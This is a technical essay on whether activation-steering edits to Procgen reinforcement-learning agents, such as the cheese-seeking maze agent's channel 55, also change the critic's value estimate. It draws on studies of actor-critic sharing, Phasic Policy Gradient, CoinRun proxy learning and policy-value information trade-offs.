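Here v is what the network detects in a region, and w is the weight it gives that region. If the edit triples w, the region's contribution to the value estimate triples when there is cheese in it, but stays at 0 when the region is empty, because v = 0. So heightened salience should amplify existing value but add none at an empty square. A researcher could test this by running the same edit with the steered location empty and then with cheese there.

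If the value estimate didn't rise in the second run, the result would be harder to interpret. Amplifying the signal for visible cheese might not raise the estimate, just as adding the cheese vector didn't make the mouse more likely to seek cheese.

The policy results already count against this simple version as an explanation of the edit to channel 55. The edit draws the mouse to empty squares in mazes without cheese, where there is nothing to amplify. It also replaces a normally negative activation with a large positive one, so it adds a new signal.

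Salience fits the Heist agent better, because zeroing the activations in three arms of its maze sent it to the fourth arm regardless of which object was there. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, the published summary of the work on that agent, calls this way of choosing between regions "spatial gating". If the edit only controls which region the network attends to, the critic's output should still depend on the object in that region, and an empty arm should add no value.

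If the edit affects only the computations that choose between up, down, left and right, the critic's output should stay the same. The gridworld vector from the previous section, which made "up" more likely on every square, seems to work at least partly this way.

The output is less likely to fall to 0, even though 0 is the true return for a mouse that stays at square 20. The critic learned to predict returns from images, and late in training the policy behaved fairly consistently for each image, so there was little pressure for the critic to learn a separate signal for whether the policy would go somewhere unusual this time. The critic would probably need further training with the edit in place before the value map fell to 0.

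An unchanged value map is consistent with redirected movement, heightened salience at an empty square, or a new goal that the critic doesn't use. It is evidence against a false belief, provided the critic's output changes when a researcher moves the real cheese. A rise in value at an empty steered location is evidence against redirected movement and simple salience, but it could come from a false belief or from a goal signal that both the actor and the critic use.

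### Belief or motivation?

In their post on the maze agent, Mini and colleagues present channel 55 as part of the agent's motivation to seek cheese. One reader asked why they didn't call it the agent's belief about where the cheese is. The reader thought this at least as likely, because moving the cheese should most straightforwardly change the agent's model of where the cheese is.

Grietzer, who had found the channel, replied that the team's main reason was that the channels differ. Several encode the cheese's position, but each seems to start a slightly different computation that encourages the mouse to go to the cheese under slightly different conditions. Grietzer suggested thinking of each channel as a "perceptual gate" to one of these computations.

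The post has some evidence for this. Setting an activation in channel 88 has almost the same effect as in channel 55, but in channel 42 the effect is very different and seems limited to certain parts of the maze. An analysis of how the activations contribute to the network's output also suggested that later layers use channels 42 and 55 very differently. The mouse can still navigate when one channel indicates cheese on the left and another indicates it on the right. Mini and colleagues point out that such conflicting signals could have seriously damaged its navigation if the network used the position of the cheese to work out where the top right was.

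These results are a good reason to doubt that the eleven channels are interchangeable copies of one belief. But they don't show that the channels are motivations. Each channel could record where the cheese is, while the later layers determine what the mouse does about it.

Turner's reply was mostly about the meaning of "motivation". He counted a change in where the agent "thinks the cheese is" as one way of changing its motivation to seek cheese. By this motivation he meant the part of the network's computation that draws the mouse toward a target location in the maze. If there is cheese, the target follows the cheese's location. He added that any motivation must eventually break down into simple operations that don't look like motivation, so it is natural to look at one of them and wonder where the motivation is.

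The reader agreed but saw a practical difference. In a more capable agent that makes complicated plans, the reader argued, changing a belief wouldn't reliably produce a chosen behavior, such as putting the red balls in the blue basket. Other parts of the agent might allow this kind of control, and the reader would call those its values. Turner accepted that changing beliefs might not reliably control such an agent, but said he was more interested in how learned motivations are structured.

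Both sides were discussing how channel 55 affects the mouse's actions, and a value reading would add evidence about whether the critic uses the channel too. The critic predicts future reward, which depends partly on where the cheese is, so it should use channel 55 if the channel is the network's general record of the cheese's position. If moving the real cheese changed the value map but editing channel 55 did not, the channel would look more like a signal for choosing moves, and the reader's interpretation would be harder to defend.

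If the value map changed with the edit, the reader's interpretation would gain some support, because the network would be using the channel's information for prediction as well as action. But a goal signal that both heads use would have the same effect, so this wouldn't refute Grietzer. Measuring the value map separately for edits to channels 42, 55 and 88 would be more informative about his suggestion. If all three changed the value map in the same way but affected the policy differently, the critic would be using them as one record of the cheese's position, and their differences would matter only for choosing moves.

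Reading the critic could only show whether the mouse's attraction to the target comes with a prediction of reward. It couldn't show that Turner is wrong, because his definition covers anything that draws the mouse toward a target that moves with the cheese.

### When the reward doesn't come

Whatever the edit does, the maze agent can't pass a test that checks whether its value estimate drops after the mouse arrives and finds no reward. The test would make sense for a person, who would soon stop expecting a reward at the end of a corridor after finding nothing there.

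The network has no memory, and Langosco and colleagues didn't use frame stacking, a common technique that gives a network the last few images along with the current one. The value estimate therefore depends only on the current image and the edit. Suppose the critic outputs 10 when the steered mouse is at square 20. If the mouse stays there and gets no reward, the image and the edit stay the same, so the critic will still output 10 after a hundred steps.

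The prediction error from PPO training shows how little of this failure the critic registers. For each step that the mouse waits, the error is

δ = 0 + γ × 10 − 10

If the value estimate stays at 10 and no reward arrives, the temporal-difference error at each step is −0.5 with γ = 0.95 and only −0.01 with γ = 0.999. If the critic could respond to the missing reward by lowering its next prediction to 0, the error would be −10 on the first step and 0 after that. The small negative errors would gradually lower the estimate toward the true return of 0 only if training continued with the edit in place.

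Under a constant edit, any network of this kind would keep a high value estimate at an empty square, so a high estimate there doesn't show that the agent's expectation of reward is unusually persistent. If the researcher removed the edit when the mouse arrived, the value estimate would return to its unedited level immediately, but only because the edit was gone. Recording the value estimate during the mouse's walk adds nothing to the value map, which already contains the critic's output for every square on the way.

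An agent with memory, such as the Sokoban agent, could in principle lower its value estimate after an expected reward did not arrive. But memory alone might not be enough. In the maze game, reaching the cheese always brought the reward, so even a network with memory would have had no examples of a missing reward to learn from.

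## Does the edit reach the critic?

A steering edit can change the value estimate only if it alters a layer that feeds the value head. All of the edits Mini and colleagues made to the maze agent do this, so they could affect its value estimate. If the policy and the critic were separate networks, an edit to the policy network would leave the value estimate unchanged, whatever the agent expected at the steered location. A researcher therefore has to check whether the edited layer feeds the value head before interpreting an unchanged value map.

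### Trunk, branch or separate network

If the edit is in the shared trunk, both heads compute their outputs from the edited activations. The value estimate can rise, fall or stay about the same, and each result is evidence about how the network uses what the edit changed.

An edit to layers that only the policy uses can't affect the critic. In the maze network, the only such layer is the final linear layer of the policy branch. If a researcher adds 3 to the score for going up, just before the network turns its scores into probabilities, the odds of going up rather than taking any other action rise about twentyfold, but the value map stays exactly the same. It would stay the same whether or not the agent expected reward above it, so the result isn't evidence either way.

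This is easy to see when the branch is one layer long. In other networks the branch has many layers, and an edit inside it can look just like the edit to channel 55. A researcher could find channels that follow the cheese, set one activation high and watch the mouse go to the chosen place, even though the edit could not affect the critic.

With separate networks, the critic receives the image but nothing from the policy network, so the researcher has to edit the critic as well. Copying the same numbers into the same channel won't work, because nothing in training makes channel 55 of one network correspond to channel 55 of the other. A method that derives the edit from images carries over better. For instance, the researcher could compute a second cheese vector from the critic's own activations.

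A matching edit to the critic may not exist. Poupart and colleagues built their gridworld vector from the gradients of action probabilities, which a critic doesn't output. The vector that draws the mouse to the top-right corner may also depend on features that a separate critic never learned.

Even with a good match, inserting a cheese signal into the critic would teach the researcher little about what the policy network computed when the mouse changed course, because a separate edit turned the mouse. If the inserted signal raises the value estimate, the researcher learns that the critic predicts more reward when its own activations indicate cheese. The researcher could have learned much the same by drawing cheese in the image.

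### An edit to the last shared layer

The mathematics is simplest at the end of the trunk. Let h be the list of numbers that both heads receive. The value head multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and adds a constant. The policy head does the same once for each action score, with one row of the matrix U for each:

V = w·h + b

s = Uh + c

If the edit adds a list of numbers d to h, the outputs become

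V′ = w·(h + d) + b = V + w·d

s′ = U(h + d) + c = s + Ud

The value estimate therefore changes by w·d and the scores change by Ud. Either change can be zero without the other being zero.

For example, suppose h has only two numbers, (2, 1), and the agent can go up or right. The score for right is the first number, the score for up is the second, and the value estimate is three times the first. The table shows two edits.

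| Edit d | Edited h | Score for up | Score for right | Probability of up | Value estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 1 | 2 | 0.27 | 6 |
| (0, 2) | (2, 3) | 3 | 2 | 0.73 | 6 |
| (1, 3) | (3, 4) | 4 | 3 | 0.73 | 9 |

Both edits raise the probability of the "up" action to 0.73, so an observer couldn't tell from the agent's choice which edit was made. But edit (0, 2) leaves the value estimate at 6, while edit (1, 3) raises it to 9.

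The edits differ by (1, 1). Applied alone, (1, 1) would raise the value estimate to 9 and add 1 to both scores, leaving the probabilities unchanged. So the agent would still have turned upward without the part of (1, 3) that raised the value. A rise in value during steering doesn't show that the agent turned because of a higher predicted reward, or even that the two changes have a common source inside the network.

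At this layer, a researcher can check by removing the part of the edit that the value head reads:

d′ = d − (w·d / w·w) w

For (1, 3), this leaves (0, 3). The probability of going up is then 0.88 and the value estimate is back at 6, so the turn didn't depend on the rise in value.

The real heads also don't use most of what their shared input, h, could contain. The maze network has 15 action scores because Langosco and colleagues used the same design for all their games. Mini and colleagues add up the resulting probabilities to get one for each of the five maze actions. Two of the moves have three outputs each, the other two have one each, and doing nothing has seven. U has 15 rows and w is a single list of weights, so the heads' outputs depend on at most 16 independent directions in h. An edit at right angles to all of them changes neither output.

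The number of directions that affect neither head depends on the length of h. PufferLib, a reinforcement learning library, uses a default length of 256 in its version of the Procgen network. If the maze agent's layer has the same width, at least 240 independent directions have no effect on either head. An unchanged value estimate therefore means only that one weighted sum has stayed the same. The layer could still contain information about reward that the value head doesn't use.

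However, w·d is zero only if d is exactly at right angles to w, which is unlikely for an edit chosen without regard to the value head. An edit that reaches the critic should therefore nearly always change its output at least slightly. If the mouse changes course but the two value maps agree to the last decimal on every square, the edit most likely never reached the critic.

Because the change w·d doesn't depend on h, a fixed edit to this layer changes the value estimate by the same amount on every square. It can raise the whole value map but can't produce a peak at the steered location. Each action's score also changes by the same amount on every square, so the edit can make "up" more likely throughout the maze but can't guide the mouse to a place that is up from some squares and down from others. For that, later layers have to combine the edit with the mouse's position.

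### Edits earlier in the trunk

Mini and colleagues made their edits after the eighth of the network's fifteen convolutions. The other seven convolutions and the linear layer after them belong to the shared trunk, so any effect of the edit that remains after these layers reaches both heads. The convolutions spread the effect outward from the edited position, and the linear layer combines information from the whole grid, so the change in value can depend on where the mouse is.

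The exact change in value is still the output with the edit minus the output without it. To predict it without running the edited network, a researcher can calculate the gradient g, which lists how fast the value estimate changes as each activation at the edited layer increases. If a is the list of activations there,

V(a + d) − V(a) ≈ g·d

This has the same form as w·d, but g depends on the image, so the same edit can have different effects on different squares. The formula is also accurate only for small edits, because the layers in between aren't linear. They include many ReLUs, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative numbers with zero.

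Channel 55's activations are normally negative away from the cheese. Mini and colleagues point out that the next residual block begins with a ReLU, so negative activations can't affect that block's convolutions. These activations still have some influence, because the block adds its input to its output and passes the sum to the third convolutional block. Setting one of them to +5.5 makes it affect the convolutions too.

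Suppose, with invented numbers, that an activation x starts at −0.5 and contributes 0.1x + 0.2 × ReLU(x) to the value estimate. At −0.5 the ReLU outputs zero, so the gradient is 0.1. The gradient predicts that raising x by 6, to 5.5, will add 0.6 to the value estimate, but the actual increase is 1.7 because the ReLU now passes the activation on. If the second weight were −0.2, the gradient would still predict a rise of 0.6, but the value estimate would fall by 0.5. Even a gradient of zero would not show that the edit cannot affect the critic, since a large edit can switch on a path that was inactive.

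The policy responds nonlinearly to steering. In one maze, Turner found that the top-right vector had minor effects at half strength and drew the mouse strongly to the top-right corner at full strength. At 20 times full strength, it made the mouse much more likely to go down or left on every square, whereas a linear response would have pushed it harder toward the top right. The critic's output passes through the same layers, so there is no reason to expect it to change in proportion to the edit.

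One way to deal with this is to average the gradient over many small steps between the original activations and the edited ones. Multiplying that average by the total change in activations gives the difference in output, apart from the error from using a finite number of steps. Mini and colleagues used this method, called integrated gradients, to compare how later layers use channels 42 and 55. It could also divide a change in the value head's output among the eleven cheese-tracking channels when a researcher edits them together.

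The depth of an edit also affects what kind of information it changes. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* reports how accurately linear probes identified the Heist agent's current target and direction of movement from each layer. Probes for the target were 99.3 percent accurate in the third convolutional layer and 76.8 percent accurate in the second fully connected layer. Probes for direction were 63.6 and 67.3 percent accurate in the same two layers. The author concludes that the network first identifies a goal and then computes how to move, and that edits to the convolutional layers work because they change the goal before the network computes the movement.

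If that is right, an edit to the third convolutional layer should be more likely to affect the critic than one to the second fully connected layer, even if both cause the same turn, because the return depends much more on which objects remain to be collected than on the direction of the next step. But the evidence for two stages comes mostly from the drop in target accuracy. Direction accuracy hardly rises overall and dips to 51.7 percent in the fourth convolutional layer. Probes also show only what information a layer contains, not whether the value head uses it.

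### Networks that share fewer layers

Engineers disagree about how much the actor and critic should share. Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues explain in *Phasic Policy Gradient* (2020) that sharing lets each use features the other has learned. But training one can interfere with training the other, and the engineer has to choose how to weight the two objectives. They found that sharing was critical in Procgen games, though it is often unnecessary for agents with simpler inputs than images.

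Nafi, Ali and Hsu compared four designs in *Analyzing the Sensitivity to Policy-Value Decoupling in Deep Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, all based on the fifteen-convolution network that the maze agent uses. The fully shared design splits only at the final heads. Late separation splits after the second convolutional block, and early separation splits after the first. Full separation uses two networks. The last column of the table gives the consequence of each design for an edit at the maze team's position, after the eighth convolution on the policy's path.

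| Design | Shared convolutions | Policy's own convolutions | Critic's own convolutions | Does the edit reach the critic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully shared | 15 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Late separation | 10 | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| Early separation | 5 | 10 | 10 | No |
| Full separation | 0 | 15 | 15 | No |

What looks like the same edit in all four agents is therefore certain to leave the value map unchanged in two of them. In the early-separation agent, moving the edit back into the first block would let it reach the critic, but that block might not yet contain a signal that can steer the mouse.

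The test is still possible when the policy and critic separate late, but the result needs more careful interpretation than in the fully shared design. After the split, the critic has five convolutions of its own, which could discard a signal that the policy's branch uses. An unchanged value map would still be informative, because the critic would have received the signal.

Nafi and colleagues trained each design on 200 levels of each of the sixteen Procgen games and tested it on new ones. Late separation did best on their main summary measure, the average of the middle half of the results. Early separation did worse, despite having more separate layers. Full separation was clearly necessary in only one game, and it took 5 to 10 hours of GPU time, compared with 3 to 4 for the fully shared network. Nafi and colleagues recommend late separation as the usual choice. The critic test could still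 be run on agents built this way, with an edit in the first two blocks.

### Phasic Policy Gradient

Cobbe and colleagues introduced Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG), which keeps the policy and critic in separate networks but still lets the policy network learn from the critic's task. Training alternates between two phases. In the policy phase, the policy network learns from PPO's clipped objective, and the critic learns to predict returns. This phase lasts 32 rounds of play, during which the training program stores the observations and the targets for the value estimates.

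The auxiliary phase uses an extra linear head on the policy network, the auxiliary value head. It shares every layer with the policy except the final one. PPG trains this head and the layers below it on the stored data by minimizing

½ E[(V_aux(s) − V_target)²] + β E[KL(π_old, π)]

The first term is the error in the auxiliary head's predictions. The second measures how far the action probabilities have moved from those at the start of the phase. β, which Cobbe and colleagues set to 1, controls how strongly the loss penalizes this change. The policy network thus learns features that help predict reward, while its behavior stays nearly the same. In nearly every Procgen game, PPG needed less experience than PPO to do well.

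A PPG agent has two outputs that predict return. An edit in the shared layers of the policy network can change the auxiliary head's prediction, but it can't affect the value network. The auxiliary head is therefore the one to read, and the value network can provide an unedited estimate for the same image.

The auxiliary head and the value network may make different predictions even without an edit. The auxiliary head learns from the stored targets, not from the value network's outputs, so nothing forces the two to agree on every square. Moon, Lee and Song (2022), in *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, nevertheless describe the auxiliary phase as distilling the value network into the policy's layers.

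The auxiliary head can also be out of date, because the layers below it keep changing during the policy phase while the head gets no training. If a researcher saves the agent just before an auxiliary phase, the head's weights may be up to 32 rounds behind. It would be safer to save the agent right after an auxiliary phase and compare the two value maps before steering. Also, only the value network graded actions during training. A rise in the auxiliary head's output would show that the edited activations support a higher prediction of reward, which is what the test needs. It would not show that the value network would predict more reward too.

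The fully separate agent in Nafi and colleagues' comparison also has an extra head on its policy network, but that head is a poor substitute because it predicts the advantage of an action rather than the return. Suppose a false cheese signal appears two moves away in an empty maze, the discount factor is 0.999, and the policy always goes toward the signal. The value estimate should rise from 0 to 9.98. The advantage of moving toward the signal would be 0, because the policy already does this, and the advantage of moving away would be only about −0.02. The advantage head's output would therefore omit nearly all of the predicted reward.

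Cobbe and colleagues also tested a single-network version of PPG, which performed almost as well as the version with two. It blocks the value head's training signal from reaching the shared layers during the policy phase and lets it through during the auxiliary phase. Activations still flow forward to the value head when the block is on, so an edit in the shared layers reaches the critic just as it does in the maze agent. But if a researcher calculates the gradient g with the block still in the code, g will be zero at every shared layer, even though the edit can change the value estimate.

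## Why do the critic and the policy disagree even without steering?

The critic and the policy can disagree in an unedited agent because the policy learns which way to go, while the critic learns how likely a reward is and how soon it will come. If several features of the training levels always appear together, the policy may depend on one and the critic on another, and nobody will notice until the levels change. The clearest example is a CoinRun agent that Langosco and colleagues described in the 2022 conference version of their study.

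### A critic that ignores the coin

A CoinRun agent starts at the left of a level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall, and reaching it ended the episode. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. The agent was still somewhat sensitive to the coin, because it missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have.

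One test of what the critic had learned compared its average value estimates on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere. Whether the coin was visible made no significant difference at any stage.

As in the maze, discounting can explain only a small part of the rise. In an episode that Langosco and colleagues present as typical, the agent reaches the end wall after about 35 steps. If it were certain to get the coin, its true return would grow by only about 3.5 percent over those steps. But a CoinRun agent can die or get stuck on the way, so its chance of success is higher near the end than at the start. The critic may have learned this from the training levels, where it was true. In a level with no coin at the end, the estimate stays high even though no reward will follow.

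They also calculated how strongly each pixel affected the value estimate, and the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. They interpreted this cautiously because the direction of a pixel's effect was often hard to interpret (deadly buzzsaws sometimes seemed to raise the value), and the coin could still have had some influence.

The coin and the end wall always appeared together in training, so a critic that responded only to the wall would have had the same prediction error as one that responded only to the coin. The wall is also larger, which may make it easier to detect. Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels made the policy much more likely to go to the coin. The critic may not have improved by the same amount, because that result only measures the agent's behavior.

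### Through the end wall

In a second experiment, Langosco and colleagues let the agent walk through the end wall. They reasoned that if the policy had generalized the same way as the critic, the agent would stay at the wall or come back to it after passing through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and walked through it every time, still heading right. In the typical episode, the value estimate peaked at around step 35, when the agent was just left of the wall.

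They concluded that the policy and the critic had learned different stand-ins for the coin. The policy had learned to move right, and the critic had learned to give high values to being at the wall. They called what the policy had learned a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". They attributed the difference to inductive biases, meaning that the policy and the critic each learn different patterns more readily. They added that an agent could fail in this way even if its critic had learned the true value function.

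The evidence for the part of this conclusion about the critic is weaker than it looks. In training, the coin stood in front of the wall and reaching the coin ended the episode, so the critic never trained on images of the agent beyond the wall, and its output there is extrapolation. The value may have dropped because the critic had learned to associate reward with the wall, or because the unfamiliar images lacked whatever had raised its output before. A researcher could separate these explanations by reading the critic's output in a level with a copy of the end wall in the middle and in a level that ends without a wall.

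A consistent agent probably would not have stayed at the wall, either. The value estimate is a prediction of return, so a peak doesn't mark a place to stop. In training, the return was highest just before the agent took the coin, when the best action was usually another step to the right. Even if the policy and the critic had agreed perfectly in training, the agent would therefore still have reached the wall with the value at its highest and "right" as the most probable action.

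The disagreement could last only because the agent was no longer learning, as the prediction error from PPO training shows. Suppose the critic outputs 9.9 just before the coin. If the agent steps right, gets a reward of 10 and ends the episode, the error is 10 − 9.9, or +0.1, so PPO slightly reinforces the step. Now suppose there is no coin, the agent can pass through the wall, and the critic outputs 6 on the other side. The error is 0.999 × 6 − 9.9, or about −3.9. If training continued in these levels, PPO would make the step through the wall less likely and, because no reward follows, lower the value estimate in front of the wall.

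The policy was extrapolating beyond the wall too. The levels ran from left to right, so moving right was a good default throughout training, and the agent may just have kept doing it. The 114 crossings show that this behavior was very regular, but not that the policy had a goal of getting as far right as possible. If the crossings were independent, a run of 114 without an exception would have less than a 5 percent chance of happening unless the true rate were above about 97 percent.

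So the labels "move right" and "move to the wall" are partly guesswork, but the mismatch between the two outputs is real. It occurred in an agent whose policy and critic share their convolutional layers, as the maze agent's do, so sharing those layers was not enough to make the two outputs generalize in the same way.

### The same move with a different value

The difference between the policy's task and the critic's gives a more specific explanation than inductive bias. Moving right was the correct choice in most CoinRun images, so the policy could do well without detecting the end of the level. That rule didn't help the critic, because it applied at the start of the level as well as at the end. The critic needed a sign that the reward was close, and the end wall was a reliable one.

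*Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) makes a general argument of this kind. Its example comes from Ninja, another Procgen game, in which the agent moves right to reach a goal worth 10. Two levels open with the same arrangement of agent, bombs and platform, one on a black background and the other on blue. The correct action in both is to move right, but a PPO agent finishes the black level in 24 steps and the blue one in 50.

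With a discount factor of 0.999, the true returns from the two opening images are about 9.77 and 9.52. Each image shows only part of the level, so the correct return can't be determined from the arrangement of objects. A critic can get both right only by recognizing the level, for instance from its background color. Raileanu and Fergus found that an agent trained on 200 levels did give the level with the black background the higher value. The background has no effect on the reward, so this association is useless in a new level, and a policy that shares the critic's features may start to depend on it too.

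Over a whole Ninja episode, the value estimate of an agent trained on 200 levels rose almost in a straight line, as the true return does, which suggests that the network had learned how many steps remained. An agent trained on 10,000 levels didn't show this pattern. It played new levels better, but its value estimates were less accurate.

Raileanu and Fergus then trained six agents on between 200 and 10,000 levels of each game. Agents trained on more levels scored higher on new levels, but their critics also had larger errors at the end of training. Raileanu and Fergus took this as support for their argument that learning accurate value estimates can make a policy generalize less well. But the number of levels alone could explain both trends, because a larger set is harder to memorize and gives the policy more to learn from.

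Their comparison of training methods is better evidence. They used separate networks for the policy and the critic, and also trained the policy network to predict an action's advantage. On a scale where ordinary PPO scores 100, this method averaged 131 on the training levels of the sixteen Procgen games and 162 on new levels. They also tried having the policy network predict value instead of advantage. In the four games where they compared the two versions, this one did worse on new levels. Both versions had a separate critic, so the difference probably comes from the features that the policy network learned in order to predict value.

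The Ninja example applies only partly to the maze agent, whose input shows the whole maze. If two mazes have different paths to the cheese, the input shows that difference, and with 100,000 training levels, memorizing each one would be much harder. But the policy and the critic still need different information. If the mouse is in a dead end with one way out, the policy only needs to find the exit, whether the cheese is 5 or 50 moves away, while the critic needs information about the rest of the maze. Maze was also one of the games in which the critic's error grew with the number of training levels, so the maze agent's critic may be less accurate than one trained on a few hundred mazes.

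### What each part encodes when the two are separate

Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) measured this difference in information directly in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on 200 levels of each of the sixteen Procgen games, with the actor and critic either sharing a network or using separate ones, and then examined the features that the policy head and the value head receive.

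Their measure was mutual information, which is the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If X and Y are unrelated, their mutual information is 0. For each trained agent, the researchers collected 65,536 steps of play and used 4,096 of those steps to estimate the mutual information. The table shows how mutual information changes in PPO agents when the actor and critic have separate networks, compared with the features of a shared network.

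| What the features contain information about | Policy's features | Critic's features |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The return that follows | +37% | +41% |
| Which action the agent took between two consecutive steps | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two sets of features come from consecutive steps | −96% | +324% |

The critic's features became much more informative about how one moment follows another and about which level the agent was in, but lost about half of their information about actions. The policy's features changed in the opposite direction in all three respects. Garcin and colleagues also checked whether separate networks did better only because they had more parameters, and found that a shared network with four times as many parameters still did worse.

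They illustrate the conflict with an imaginary assembly line. An agent inspects parts one at a time, accepting the good ones and rejecting the defective ones. Correct decisions earn more than mistakes, and accepting a defective part ends the episode. The most compact features that allow perfect decisions have only two states, "accept" and "reject". The critic needs features that track how many parts are left, because the return depends on that number. If each correct decision earns 1 and there is no discounting, an agent that makes no mistakes has a value of 5 with five parts left and 2 with two parts left, whether the next part is good or defective.

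An agent given only the critic's value estimate couldn't tell which parts to accept, so its best option would be to reject everything and avoid ending the episode early. If it were instead given only "accept" or "reject" for each part, it would make perfect decisions but couldn't predict its return. A shared network can in principle keep both kinds of information, but Garcin and colleagues argue that it generally can't give both the actor and the critic their ideal features, especially when its capacity is limited.

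The second row of the table doesn't fit a simple division of labor between the networks. Separating them increased the policy network's information about the return by 37 percent, almost as much as it increased the critic's, even though the policy network was no longer trained to predict value. Garcin and colleagues considered two explanations. The policy network might have become better at extracting this information, or the agent might have started to visit places whose images contained more of it.

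To decide between the two explanations, the researchers divided the information in the policy's features by the information available in the images. The ratio was 89.3 percent in the shared network and 90.1 percent in the separate one, a difference well within the margin of error. This favors the second explanation. The critic helps determine which actions PPO reinforces, so it also affects which images the agent later sees. The estimates are rough for inputs as large as images, and some ratios exceeded 100 percent before the researchers capped them.

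A policy network can therefore contain a lot of information about future reward, so a lack of it can't be the general reason the two outputs disagree. But mutual information doesn't show which features the information comes from. In CoinRun's training levels, the coin, the end wall and the agent's progress through the level all carried information about the return. Two networks could score equally well on this measure and still respond differently when a researcher moves the coin.

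The conflict also depends on which value information the policy learns. Phasic Policy Gradient, which trains the policy network on the critic's task in a separate phase, improves performance, and this seems to contradict the argument by Raileanu and Fergus. Garcin and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment that varied the amount of gameplay data used in this phase. The policy's value information and its performance improved only with large, varied batches. They suggest that the network learns facts about value that hold across levels when trained on such batches, and is more likely to memorize particular levels when trained on small ones. If so, some value information is useful for acting, and the conflict comes mainly from information that identifies a level.

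### Distance without direction

Even a perfect value estimate can leave out what the agent needs in order to act. Hyeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations*, show this with an agent on a number line that moves one step left or right and gets −1 for every step until it reaches its goal. The best possible value from state s with goal g is

V*(s, g) = −(1 − γ^|s−g|) / (1 − γ)

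In the formula, value depends only on the distance to the goal. With γ = 0.9 and a goal three steps away, the value is −2.71 whether the goal is on the left or the right. A network that stored only the distance could therefore predict value exactly, but its policy would receive the same input in both cases and would have no information about which way to move.

An agent could choose its direction by comparing the values of neighboring states. If the goal is three steps to the right, the value is −1.9 one step to the right and −3.44 one step to the left, so an agent that could try both moves and compare the values would go right. A PPO policy doesn't make this comparison, but a researcher who draws a value map does. The values on the map can therefore rise toward a target even if the features used to compute them contain nothing that could turn the agent in that direction.

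Hyeon and colleagues measure what a compressed description of the goal, Z, leaves out. The missing action information is I(A; G | S, Z), which is how much the full goal G would still reveal about the best action A to someone who already knew the state S and the description Z. If it is zero, Z is sufficient for acting. Replacing A with the value V gives the corresponding test for predicting value. For any description that passes the value test, they prove that

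I(A; G | S, Z) = I(A; G | S, V) − I(A; Z | S, V)

Suppose goals on the number line are equally likely to lie to the left or right. Someone who knows the state and the value still lacks one bit of information, the direction to the goal. Z supplies that bit if it is s − g, whose sign gives the direction, but not if it is the distance, which the value already determines.

Hyeon and colleagues' main experiments use a different kind of agent, which learns from a fixed set of recordings and has two levels. A planner picks a nearby subgoal and passes a compressed description of it to a controller, which carries out the movements. Existing methods train this description to predict value. They compared that approach with training the description along with the controller to predict actions.

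In the first test, the controllers received correct subgoals from optimal solutions to simulated cube tasks, so the planner's mistakes couldn't affect the result. The controller with value-trained descriptions succeeded much less often than the one with action-trained descriptions. Its value estimates still rose toward the goal along most stretches of the optimal solutions, so the value function wasn't the problem. In complete agents, switching to the action-trained description raised the success rate from 16 to 41 percent on one set of three-cube tasks, from 1 to 28 percent on the four-cube version, and from 5 to 53 percent on cube tasks with images as input.

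Some of this gain could come from the action-trained description adapting to the controller as the two learned together, rather than from the information it contained. The value-trained description could not adapt in this way because it was already fixed when the controller began to learn.

A smaller experiment avoids this problem. Hyeon and colleagues built a 4×4 grid with two cubes and six actions, where they could calculate the best actions and all the information measures exactly. For each of many descriptions, they tested a policy that mixed the best actions for all the goals the description could stand for. Success depended much more on the missing action information than on the missing value information. A policy given only the directions to the goal tended to succeed, although it lacked the distances needed to predict value. The exact value alone did not distinguish goals that needed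 different actions.

These agents choose among many goals and learn from recordings, so we can't use their success rates to estimate how often the maze agent's two outputs disagree. The argument about distance and direction also applies to the maze agent. Channel 55 follows the cheese's position, and later layers could use it to compute a direction for the policy and a distance for the critic. If these two computations use partly different connections, an artificial signal in the channel could produce a convincing direction without a convincing distance, or the reverse. Training made both computations work for real cheese in the top-right region, but it didn't require them to respond alike to an activation of +5.5 somewhere else.

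### The disagreement before the edit

Even without steering, the CoinRun agent walks through the permeable wall, and its value estimate peaks before it gets there. This mismatch could be mistaken for an effect of steering. If a researcher steered the agent to a spot beyond the wall and saw the value estimate fall as it passed through, that fall would not be enough to show that the edit had redirected the agent's movement without creating an expectation of reward.

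In the maze, the researcher could count the squares where the most probable move leads to a lower value estimate. If there are 30 such squares out of 100 without the edit and 34 with it, the edit accounts for a net increase of only 4. The researcher would also need to compare individual squares, because an edit could remove the mismatch on ten squares and create it on ten others without changing the total.

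The baseline rate of disagreement has to come from the same mazes as the steering test. The critic and the policy are most likely to agree in the kinds of places where the agent trained, so a low mismatch rate in mazes with cheese at the top right is weak evidence about steering to the bottom left. For that target, the researcher needs the unedited network's value map with real cheese placed there. If the value estimate doesn't rise near real cheese, a flat map during steering to the same square isn't evidence against the agent expecting reward there.

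## How well does a critic's estimate track the reward that will come?

On states like those it was trained on, a critic's estimate usually rises and falls with the expected reward, though it can be far from the true return. On unfamiliar states, it can be badly wrong even when it predicts a near-certain outcome. Critics also respond to cues that accompanied reward during training without causing it, so a steering edit could raise the value estimate by inserting such a cue.

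### One change at a time in Crafter

The experiment closest to the critic test edits the observation instead of the activations. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) trained a PPO agent on Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. They then changed one element of a saved game state at a time and recorded the critic's output.

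Crafter has 22 achievements, such as making a stone pickaxe or collecting a diamond. Each gives a reward of 1, but only the first time in an episode. Gaining a point of health adds 0.1, and losing one subtracts 0.1. Most of the reward is therefore limited, and each new achievement leaves less to collect. The agent has no memory, yet its value estimate starts high and falls to near zero as the achievements run out.

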